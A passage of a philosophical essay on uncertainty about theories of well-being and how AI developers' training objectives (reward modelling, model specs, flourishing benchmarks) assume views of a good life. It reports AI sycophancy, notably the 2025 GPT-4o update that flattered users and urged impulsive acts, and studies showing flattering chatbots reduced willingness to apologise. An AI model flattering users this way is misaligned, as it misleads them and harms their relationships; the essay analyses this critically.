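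A programme that maximised satisfied desires might instead give her a single overwhelming desire that a certain lamp stay on, and then leave it on. She might feel no pleasure at all, like Parfit's addict, so a hedonist would see no benefit. Preference theorists would disagree about her. On a theory that adds up every desire, weighted by its strength, she could be doing extremely well, but on one that counts only the desires she had beforehand, the programme has ruined her life. Both versions would recommend a bed net for a child at risk of malaria, so even within one family of theories, agreement in ordinary cases is a poor guide to agreement in unusual ones.

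Objective lists can produce strange ideals too. If achievement and knowledge have enough weight, a programme might drive Maya to write masterpieces in constant misery. A theorist can avoid this result by giving pleasure more weight, but that moves the theory closer to hedonism.

Defenders of convergence can fairly reply that no adviser has these options today, and that they were only making a claim about decisions people actually face. But milder versions exist, such as a chatbot that learns to flatter its users because it was trained on their approval. A mistake about well-being would also matter most in the extreme cases. If hedonism is true, refusing the device could deprive Maya of more well-being than all the programme's ordinary work provides, and if it is false, installing the device could destroy nearly everything that makes her life good.

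### When to rely on agreement

A recommendation is safest when the option is at least as good as the alternatives in every respect that matters under any of the theories. Treating Maya's depression probably meets this condition. The adviser can recommend it without knowing how often the theories agree in general, however many options the programme considers, as long as no alternative is better in any of these respects.

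Most choices involve some sacrifice, and in those cases the adviser has to check whether the theories agree about the particular decision. An average agreement of 83% doesn't help much when a student is choosing between a passion and a career, or when Maya would enjoy the job more but wants to write.

Past agreement between the theories is weakest as evidence about options unlike any that people have tried, especially when the optimiser can directly change people's desires, moods or judgements. A programme could reduce this risk by considering only familiar kinds of life, or by asking supporters of rival theories to examine the winning option before anyone acts on it. Either rule would keep Maya away from the device and the lamp, but it would not be neutral. If a hedonist thinks the device offers the best life available, the programme would be rejecting that life because of theories the hedonist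 believes are false.

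## Whether weighing several theories at once is neutral

The adviser could try to satisfy the hedonist by weighting each theory by their *credence* in it, which is their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it is true. An adviser with credence 0.48 in hedonism and 0.52 in preference theory would let both affect the advice. This approach keeps each theory whole and weighs its implications, whereas Hersch's compromise kept one requirement from each family of theories.

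MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this approach at length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They mostly discuss uncertainty about right and wrong, but they think people can be uncertain about their own good in the same way. In one of their examples, Rebecca gives equal credence to the theory that a good life is a pleasant one and the theory that it is a life of self-realisation. She could choose a decadent life with almost no self-realisation, a secluded life of study with almost no pleasure, or a middle path on which she gives up only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. They think she should clearly take the middle path, although each theory ranks one of the other lives slightly higher.

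Their main rule is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, which in Maya's case means how good it would be for her. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *a* is

E(a) = Σ cⱼvⱼ(a), summed over every theory *j*

where cⱼ is the adviser's credence in theory *j* and vⱼ(a) is the choiceworthiness of *a* according to that theory. The adviser picks the option with the highest E.

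Decision theorists usually handle uncertainty about facts by weighing the possibilities, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that uncertainty about values should be handled the same way. Suppose Sophie wonders whether chickens are persons, but can't tell whether she is unsure what chickens experience or unsure what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

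A simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory one thinks most likely to be true. The adviser would then always follow preference theory. But if the adviser divides it into a summative and a global version, with credence 0.26 in each, hedonism becomes the favourite even though the adviser's credence in it hasn't changed. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if a person is certain never to face a situation where their verdicts differ. Someone might have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that give priority to the worse off. If those 98 count as separate theories on this test, the person would have to follow utilitarianism even when all of them imply that its recommendation is wrong.

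### Putting the theories on one scale

Suppose Maya can take the job, finish the novel at home, finish it at a writers' retreat, or take a bookkeeping course that she would neither want nor enjoy.

| | Job | Novel at home | Novel at a retreat | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism (credence 0.48) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference theory (credence 0.52) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the adviser uses these numbers as they are, the job scores 0.48 and either way of finishing the novel scores 0.52. But the numbers show only how the options compare under each theory. Hedonism would be represented equally well if all its scores were doubled, and the job would then have the highest total. To add the scores up, the adviser has to *normalise* them, which means putting both theories on a common scale.

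The table already gives the theories equal ranges, because each theory's scores run from 0 to 1. The adviser could instead give them equal variances, so that each theory's scores are equally spread out around their average. This means dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is about 0.43 for hedonism and 0.5 for preference theory. The top score rises to about 2.31 for hedonism and 2 for preference theory. After weighting by credence, the job wins by 1.11 to 1.04.

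Other methods are possible too, and they also disagree:

| What the adviser makes equal | Job | Novel, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Range, from the worst option to the best | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Gap between the average and the best | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Gap between the worst and the average | 1.92 | 1.04 |
| Variance | 1.11 | 1.04 |

Neither the adviser's credences nor the theories have changed from one row to the next.

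### Whether one can be fair to a theory

The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended equal ranges as a principle of "fair competition among moral theories", comparable to counting every voter's ballot equally. Amartya Sen had already criticised the same rule as a way of comparing people. He pointed out that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as scoring each person's worst option 0 and making that person's scores add up to 1. In Maya's case, the job would come out ahead under that rule.

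Giving theories equal ranges also gives a lot of influence to those that put most options at one extreme or the other. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony up to saving ten billion lives. With equal ranges, telling one lie is as bad under the ban as causing all that agony is under utilitarianism. This implies that she should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. Giving theories equal variances instead reduces the influence of such polarised theories. In Maya's case, preference theory is outweighed because it is the more polarised of the two, with half the options at each extreme.

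They also give two general arguments for equal variances. The first is that a theory that rates every option the same has no influence on the decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being uniform. If the scores are treated as coordinates, this distance is proportional to their standard deviation. The second is that theories have equal voting power if a tiny increase in one's credence in any of them would improve the expected result by the same amount, judged by that theory's own standard. This also leads to equal variances.

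These arguments are less decisive than they sound. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) show that one way of defining an equal say also leads to equal ranges, given different but reasonable assumptions. They prefer variance only tentatively, and a collaborator on the project wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

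Andrew Sepielli objects to the appeal to fairness because a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness can't show how much is at stake on each theory. They think giving each theory an equal say is still a reasonable way to avoid bias when there is no fact about how the stakes compare. That seems right, but the adviser must judge when there is such a fact. An objective-list theorist might agree with hedonists about how good an evening's pleasure is and also count friendship and knowledge as goods. In units of pleasure, more is then often at stake on the list theory than on hedonism, so the list theory should have more influence for the same credence, and an equal say would remove this difference.

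Equal scaling also gives an odd result for someone who loses their values one at a time. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, Meursault stops believing that art matters, then that other people do, and finally that his own happiness does. He feels that less is at stake at each step. But a rule that gives every theory the same spread would keep the stakes the same size until he lost his last value, when they would drop to zero.

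### What else the adviser has to decide

The set of options also affects the result. Suppose the bookkeeping course, which nobody was going to recommend, is cancelled. The two theories then have the same standard deviation, and the novel wins by 1.10 to 1.02. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no method of normalising can avoid this kind of dependence on irrelevant options unless it lets one theory alone determine the result or sometimes picks an option over one that every theory ranks higher.

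Scaling each theory over all the decisions a person might face could reduce the problem, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this approach. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the options at hand, because nobody can survey every conceivable option, though MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that My Favourite Theory and variance normalisation share another defect, since they can both recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

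It is unclear how many options there are. If writing at home and writing at a retreat count as one option, there are again only three, and the novel wins. MacAskill and colleagues would give each option a share of the space of possibilities, so that dividing an option also divides its share. The answer then no longer depends on how finely the adviser describes the options, but somebody has to set the shares. The novel wins if all writing gets one third, but the job wins if each way of writing gets a quarter.

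The adviser must also decide which theories to include and how much credence to give each. Even if the adviser starts with equal credences, the weight each theory gets depends on how the theories are listed. Hedonism, preference theory and objective-list theory would get a third each, but preference theory would get half of the total if its summative and global versions were listed separately. Copying philosophers' opinions would also require guesswork, because the PhilPapers Survey didn't offer life-satisfaction theory as an answer.

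Weighing several theories also requires deciding whose credences count, since Maya may be certain of a theory that the adviser thinks unlikely. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* distinguishes our uncertainty about morality from the fact that other people will reach different conclusions, and notes that philosophers have developed separate research programmes in response. An adviser who carefully spreads credence over five theories has dealt with the uncertainty, but Maya can still ask why the adviser's doubts should affect her life.

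Theories that allow no trade-offs can determine the result even at very low credence. Suppose the adviser has 1% credence in the view that closeness to God is good for people and that no amount of anything else could make up for losing it. If the loss counts as infinitely bad, any option that risks it has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and the other 99% no longer matters. If the adviser also gives some credence to a rival religion on which the same option is infinitely good, the sum has no defined value.

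MacAskill and colleagues reject giving such views zero credence as a solution, because evidence for them is easy to imagine. They note that infinite stakes cause the same problem when people are uncertain about facts, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution to that either. They also suggest treating such a theory as only a ranking, or choosing a scale on which its supreme good has an ordinary value and everything else has almost none. Either would keep a 1% credence from determining the advice. A believer could fairly object that the adviser chose the scale to get that result.

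### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) sketched a way to avoid putting the theories on a common scale. In his *moral parliament*, which he called a metaphor and "a bit under-determined", imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to one's credence in it, and they bargain and vote on what to do. Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest more detailed rules in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The delegates may trade votes and propose compromises. They then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a small group of delegates is worth bargaining with. In fact the option with the most votes wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, one can stipulate that they never notice the deception, as real politicians soon would.

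Suppose Maya could also work part-time, which scores 0.50 on hedonism and 0.53 on preference theory. With equal ranges, its expected choiceworthiness is about 0.516, so the novel still narrowly wins with 0.52. In the parliament, if the 48 hedonists and 52 preference theorists failed to agree, they would expect a lottery worth 0.48 to the hedonists and 0.52 to the preference theorists, each by their own standard. Both sides would do better by agreeing to vote for part-time work.

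Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise. The parliament has the advantage of not comparing units across theories, but its rules favour some theories over others. If the delegates knew that a simple majority would decide, the 52 preference theorists could choose the novel and ignore the hedonists. The lottery strengthens minorities because its designers want compromise, and a theory on which compromise is usually a mistake would do worse under it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) use bargaining theory to develop the proposal in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In any bargain, each side's leverage depends partly on what happens if the talks fail, so somebody has to choose that fallback.

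Newberry and Ord admit that finding the best rules may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They also admit that the parliament can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Settling all of Maya's future decisions in a single session would avoid this, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to.

### Uncertainty about the method

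An adviser who is unsure whether to equalise ranges or variances could give some credence to each method and weigh the results. But that requires a method for weighing methods, and the adviser could be unsure about that too, and so on without end.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone faces an infinite regress. Even if a person could be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that they could be uncertain at every level at once. Human minds are limited, and most people struggle even to understand what uncertainty at the fourth level would be. Under the rule they sketch, people go up the levels until they reach one where they have no doubts, then act on the principle they find there. The rule has to apply even to people who doubt it, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is true of every theory. "Deal with uncertainty however you see fit" also applies to people whether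 or not they believe it. The problem arises for anyone who thinks that some choices are more rational than others, since they can doubt their own standard of rationality.

These replies show that the adviser can act without first settling an infinite series of questions. They don't make the result neutral, because the adviser stops at some principle without weighing it against its rivals. If that principle is "equalise the variances", Maya should take the job, and if it is "equalise the ranges", she should finish the novel.

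### What people would agree to want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would agree to want if people knew more and reasoned better. The AI's designers would then not have to weigh theories of the good themselves. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known.

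Besides knowing more and thinking faster, people would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI should not count the murder among his wishes. They would also have "grown up farther together", so the AI predicts how people would influence one another rather than what each would decide alone.

Hardly anyone would object to correcting Fred about the diamond, but the other conditions are more controversial. Extrapolating from the people we wish we were gives our ideals authority over our desires, although Maya might wish she were less ambitious only because her father has shamed her. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include social influences that make people nicer, and says it may leave out others, such as trashy television. Elders who keep their community apart might say that growing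 up with outsiders makes people lose their faith.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI should extrapolate people only in ways they would want, so they could reject a condition they disliked. But programmers must first choose a procedure for finding out what people would want, and they can't use its result to make that choice. The proposal also makes idealised wishes the final test. An objective-list theorist can accept this if idealised people would recognise what is good, but if they wouldn't, the AI will follow their wishes anyway.

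People might still disagree after all this. The AI would act only where their wishes cohere. For Yudkowsky this isn't a majority vote, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI therefore has to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which raises the problem of scale again. Where the answer depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

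It would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. This is sensible caution in a machine that might be too powerful to correct, but it favours people who are content with things as they are. If half of humanity's idealised selves wanted a radical cure for suffering and the other half opposed it, the opponents would probably block it.

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this kind of reasoning to human advisers, because they are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering with people for their own good. He thinks an adviser should defer to Fred if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees.

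### Less dependence on one view

A defender of these methods can concede that they are not neutral and claim only that they make us less dependent on any one view. Whether that is true depends largely on the options. Suppose each of Rebecca's extreme lives scores 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, and the middle path scores 0.99 on both. The middle path then wins unless one theory has more than 99% of the total weight, with credence and scale combined, so Rebecca can ignore almost every dispute about normalisation.

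Maya's original four options included no such compromise, so the scale determined the result. The adviser can still calculate the result on several scales and tell Maya what it depends on. People with very different conceptions of the good can also accept the reason for hedging, which is that any theory might be wrong. But someone certain of hedonism will reject that reason, and giving hedonism a credence of 0.48 is already a judgement about how plausible it is.

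The device that would keep Maya in constant pleasure is a harder test. Suppose it offers 1,000 times as much pleasure as the job, and the adviser keeps the scale on which the job scores 1 on hedonism and the novel scores 1 on preference theory. If the device scores at least 0 on preference theory, its expected choiceworthiness is at least 480, and it would beat the novel even if the adviser had only 1% credence in hedonism. If the adviser makes the ranges equal instead, the device can score no more than 0.48 and the novel wins. But the adviser then avoids recommending the device only by assuming that hedonism can never have more at stake than preference theory, and a hedonist will reply that here it has 1,000 times as much.

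## What AI developers' choices of objective assume about a good life

Maya might ask a chatbot instead of the adviser. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use such AI systems each month. The chatbot's developer has to decide in advance what a good reply would be, for Maya and for everyone else who asks.

### Six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with.

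| Target | What Maya's assistant would do | A problem that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Edit chapter nine because she typed "edit chapter nine" | Literal obedience can defeat her purpose, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold |
| Expressed intentions | Work out what she hopes the edit will achieve | People can intend something misinformed, irrational or harmful |
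| Revealed preferences | Infer from her mornings at the desk that she wants to write | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Do what she would want if she were rational and informed | Rational, informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interests or well-being | Do what is best for her, objectively speaking | What is in one person's interest may wrong somebody else |
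| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | Somebody has to choose the values and needs the right to do so |

A developer can aim at Maya's instructions, intentions or preferences without claiming that this makes her better off. Aiming at her well-being requires a view of what well-being is. Gabriel thinks disagreement about this is fairly limited, because most people accept core elements such as health, shelter, education and relationships. This agreement is a good reason to build assistants that don't damage people's health, but Maya's problem is that she can't have all the core elements at once.

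Gabriel prefers to align AI with values, expressed as principles that let people direct a system within limits. One example is Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm others.

He also doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first work out how to align AI with any values at all and then give it whichever values we choose. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This method suits moral theories on which we should produce the most good. It is less obvious how to train such a system to give people *enough* of something, or to respect a right that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

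Theories of well-being differ in the same way. A hedonist can at least imagine a single number for how good Maya's life is, but an objective-list theorist who thinks that friendship and achievement can't be compared can't give one. Developers can now write principles in ordinary English and train a language model to follow them, so the method probably constrains the choice of values less than it did in 2020. But someone still has to decide which replies training rewards over others.

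Some researchers hope to avoid that decision by having systems learn values from examples of human conduct. Gabriel replies that they must still decide whose conduct to include, whether to exclude people who behave appallingly, and how to recognise a moral expert if they want the system to imitate one.

### How approval becomes a score

Developers train language models on human ratings in roughly four steps:

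1. The model writes several replies to the same message.
2. People say which reply they think is better.
3. The developers fit a second model that gives each reply a number, called its reward, so that the replies people tend to pick get higher numbers.
4. They adjust the first model to make high-reward replies more likely.

The third step needs an assumption about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the most common one:

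P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that someone chooses option *c*, and E[U(c)] is how much value they expect from it. β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost never make a mistake. With β set to 1 and only two replies, A and B, the formula implies that

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where r is a reply's reward and P is the share of people who pick A.

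Suppose Maya writes that she is exhausted and asks whether to give up the novel. One reply praises her courage and urges her on, and another asks what she would miss if she took the job. If 75% of raters prefer the first reply, its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. If 60% prefer it, the difference is about 0.41. In either case, the model learns to praise people like Maya.

The reward doesn't record why people chose as they did. The 25% who rejected the praise may have misread it, or they may be hedonists who think Maya should rest. The formula treats both as random error around a scale that everyone shares, so it doesn't distinguish disagreement about the good life from carelessness.

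This objective resembles preference theory more than any other theory of well-being, since a reply counts as better if people prefer it. But few preference theorists would defend this version, because it counts what people want when they rate replies, whether or not they are well informed, and covers their preferences about replies, not about their lives. The rater often isn't the person who asked. Maya's global preference to be a novelist counts only if it affects which reply somebody picks.

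Companies also use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several, including whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them. OpenAI adds that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes how the model behaves. Someone therefore has to decide how much a user's approval counts against everything else, which is the same problem the adviser faced when combining hedonism with preference theory.

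### When people approve of flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI got the weights of its reward signals wrong in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

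In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. To reach that judgement, OpenAI had to use some standard other than user approval.

Experiments suggest that the problem goes well beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, they sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the rates may have changed.

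The researchers then measured how such replies affect people. In one of three experiments, 800 people in the United States discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse or to disapprove of what the person had done. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "honest".

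Some of the difference may be due to criticism rather than flattery, because the other chatbot disapproved. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that set out several points of view. The study assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small (0.20 standard deviations), and they didn't spend less time with other people. People with the flattering chatbot had come to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people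 in their lives.

In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it usually said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

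Whether these results show that flattery is bad for people depends on the theory of well-being. Someone who counts only present preferences can say that most people got what they wanted. A preference theorist who requires accurate information can disagree, since people who mistake a repetition of their own view for an objective opinion are not well informed. But nobody has tested what they would choose if they understood this. A hedonist would have to weigh the better mood after each conversation against the less satisfying time with friends, and neither experiment measured the net effect. On most objective-list theories, becoming less willing to repair a friendship is a loss even if it feels fine.

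Part of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never gets an apology. That may be a good moral reason to train models differently, but it doesn't show that the user is worse off. Still, approval of a reply is a reliable sign that it did someone good only under the crudest version of preference theory.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, proposed two remedies. The company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and it would give them more control over the chatbot's personality, because a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. The first remedy favours Maya's later verdict over her present one, but the chatbot might still improve that verdict by changing what she wants. The second respects her choices, but if most people prefer a flatterer once they have tried one, many will choose flattery again.

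### Standards for a role

Better ratings would not solve the whole problem if preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of already having them. Maya may have no settled preference between the novel and the job until somebody asks her, and her answer may depend on how they ask. Some of her values may also be incommensurable, meaning they can't be ranked on a common scale, but a reward model will still rank her options.

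The paper adds that a reward model typically treats preferences as fixed and independent of their setting, though Maya's are neither. The usual theory of rational choice also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so it doesn't rule out malicious ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. They think learning rewards from people's choices can still work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another, but that an assistant with a broad range of tasks should follow the ideal of a good assistant.

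Roles do settle many cases. A good editor tells Maya that chapter nine drags, even if she would rate praise more highly, because honest criticism is part of an editor's job. The editor can do this without knowing whether literature is worth her misery. A tool for managing diabetes can likewise aim at healthy blood sugar, which supporters of nearly every theory of well-being want for the patient. The approach works less well for a general-purpose assistant, because people use it as editor, career adviser and confidant in the same conversation. An editor would help with the chapter, while a good friend might ask when she last took a day off. To decide which a good assistant would do, the people negotiating the standard must agree on how much an assistant should care about the rest of her life, and they may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about well-being.

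### Explicit well-being objectives

Some researchers want developers to say openly what a good life is and to test their systems against it. Hilliard and colleagues made an early attempt with the Flourishing AI Benchmark, published in 2025. According to Ruan, Teubner and Bremen's *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), it evaluates models' replies on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning, character, health, financial stability and faith. In a first test of 28 models, the weak points included faith and spirituality, character and virtue, and meaning and purpose.

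The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. A model that scored 80 on six dimensions and 20 on faith would have an arithmetic mean of 71.4 but a geometric mean of 65.6, and a zero on any dimension would make the total zero. A developer therefore can't fully offset terrible advice about relationships with excellent advice about money. This builds in the view that strength in one part of life can't fully make up for weakness in another, which a hedonist has no reason to accept. An atheist could fairly question whether a low score on faith should count against an assistant at all.

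The benchmark's designers chose what it rewards. If developers only use it to compare models, it resembles a survey with several questions, and nobody has to act on the total score. It becomes an objective once developers train models to score higher on it. Users would then get advice shaped by its seven dimensions, whether or not they agreed that those dimensions describe a good life. Paternalism is therefore a more serious charge against training on the benchmark than against publishing the results.

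*Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper whose 16 co-authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and should also help people flourish. It describes hedonic, desire-based, objective-list and perfectionist theories of well-being and declines to choose between them. It argues that flourishing depends on elements of all four, which can reinforce one another: virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, and achieving these brings satisfaction and happiness.

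That isn't true of Maya's life, though it may be true of many others. Her discipline helps her write but makes her unhappy, so an assistant that recognises all four kinds of good still has to decide which matters most when they conflict.

Laukkonen and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that users and communities should decide what the system pursues. One person may want an assistant that simply follows orders, while another may ask for one that holds them to their long-term goals. They contrast this "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition", in which others define people's goals for them. They also point out that a focus on safety involves unstated values. An assistant that refuses to help with a bomb but helps to make a factory farm more efficient reflects a judgement about whose suffering counts.

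Consent is a fairly good answer to the charge when Maya makes the choice herself. If she tells the assistant to stop her working past midnight, it isn't imposing anything on her by doing so. But the paper also proposes changes that developers would make before any user can consent. They would train models on more "prosocial" text and on a wider range of ethical traditions, and would use filters to distinguish politeness from "genuine moral depth". Someone must decide what moral depth is before Maya opens an account, and most users probably never change the defaults.

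*Optimising for Flourishing*, from August 2026, is more specific about the numbers. It proposes six dimensions of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. (The last concerns ecosystems, so it goes beyond what is good for any one person.) Society would choose weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum would be the flourishing score, F. A new measure, Return on Flourishing, divides the change in F by the cost of bringing it about. The paper also suggests that AI systems could maximise

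R = αΠ + βF

where Π stands for profit, engagement, efficiency or output, and α and β are weights. As AI makes goods more abundant, F should come to dominate.

Suppose that, compared with the novel, the job would change Maya's scores by +1 for physical, +2 for emotional, +3 for financial, +1 for relational and −3 for spiritual well-being, which includes meaning and purpose, and would leave the score for the planet unchanged. With equal weights, the job scores about 0.67 higher than the novel. If spiritual well-being has half the total weight and the other five dimensions share the rest equally, the job scores 0.8 lower. Maya probably cares about meaning more than most people do, so using society's weights could rank her options wrongly by her own standards.

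Ruan and colleagues would normally approve an AI project only if the total score improves, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, no group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds when the weights change, and no feasible alternative does better. They imagine a company whose AI system raises output by 15% and reduces errors by 12%, while its workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning. The project would not automatically pass, and the company would have to redesign it.

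These rules would prevent many bad decisions. They would probably stop an AI career adviser from moving people like Maya into offices, because whether the move counts as a gain or a loss depends on the weights. But they might also rule out an adviser that kept such people writing, if misery took their emotional well-being below the threshold. Maya would then carry on as she was, because the rules default to whatever happens without the project.

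To limit paternalism, the paper proposes that the people affected, together with ethical and legal requirements, help set the weights and thresholds, so that the organisation using the system can't set them alone. This protects workers from their employer, but gives less protection to a person whose values differ from those of the other participants. *Positive Alignment* would at least let her choose a different assistant.

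### What the companies say

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values because they increasingly face situations their instructions don't cover. It organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

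Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the first value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". This is close to Haybron and Tiberius's proposal to promote whatever people see as good for them, except that what matters to Maya needn't be part of her own good. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These descriptions don't define the human good as pleasure, satisfied preferences or an objective list, but the emphasis on agency still favours one view of a good life over that of the elders who expect obedience.

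OpenAI responds to the concern about paternalism by dividing authority. The company writes the Spec and sets boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI said of an earlier version that users and developers could override most of the guidelines, and that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". Maya can therefore change much about her assistant, but not the boundaries.

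The five values could also support different replies to her. If she asks only for encouragement, faithfulness to her intent is a reason to give it, honesty is a reason to mention how few readers she is likely to have, and care is a reason to ask about her exhaustion. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version philosophically similar to the old one, which he thought solid. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

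OpenAI is more definite about people in distress. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an October 2025 update, and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. Nearly every theory of well-being endorses helping someone in a crisis to find support, so this goal needs little defence. However, the figure covers only the model's replies, so it doesn't show what happened to the people who received them.

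Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own replies against a written list of principles. The model's judgements replace many of the human ratings. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the principles come from sources such as human rights law and codes of ethics. What counts as good depends on which principles the developer selects and how the model interprets them. Critics can read and dispute a written list more easily than ratings, because nobody can tell from a reward of 1.10 what the raters had in mind. But Laukkonen and colleagues note that the method is less suited to deep personalisation, so a user who rejects one of the principles may not be able to remove it.

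### An assistant that only follows instructions

A developer who finds this too presumptuous could build an assistant that does only what Maya says. *Positive Alignment* questions whether such an agent is ideal. It argues that a good doctor doesn't merely carry out a patient's instructions, and that clients go to lawyers for their judgement, although the client still makes the final decision.

For many requests, the simple assistant avoids the question. It can correct the spelling in chapter nine of Maya's novel without a view on whether she should be writing one. The developer can also defend the design as easier to control, or as respecting Maya's right to run her own life, and neither reason depends on a theory of well-being.

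Then Maya asks, "What would be best for me?" The assistant can't follow this instruction without some idea of what is good for her. It could decline to answer, or ask what matters to her and work from that. It could also list the advantages of each option, but its training data determines whether the list starts with salary or achievement, and whether it includes loneliness.

Maya's instructions can also conflict. In January, she tells the assistant never to let her work past midnight. In March, at one in the morning, she tells it to ignore that rule and help her finish a scene. Obeying the latest instruction puts her present desire above her plan for her life as a whole, while enforcing the earlier rule does the opposite. Preference theorists disagree about which matters more. The developer could let Maya decide in advance which instruction should take priority, but would still need a default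 for users who never thought about it.

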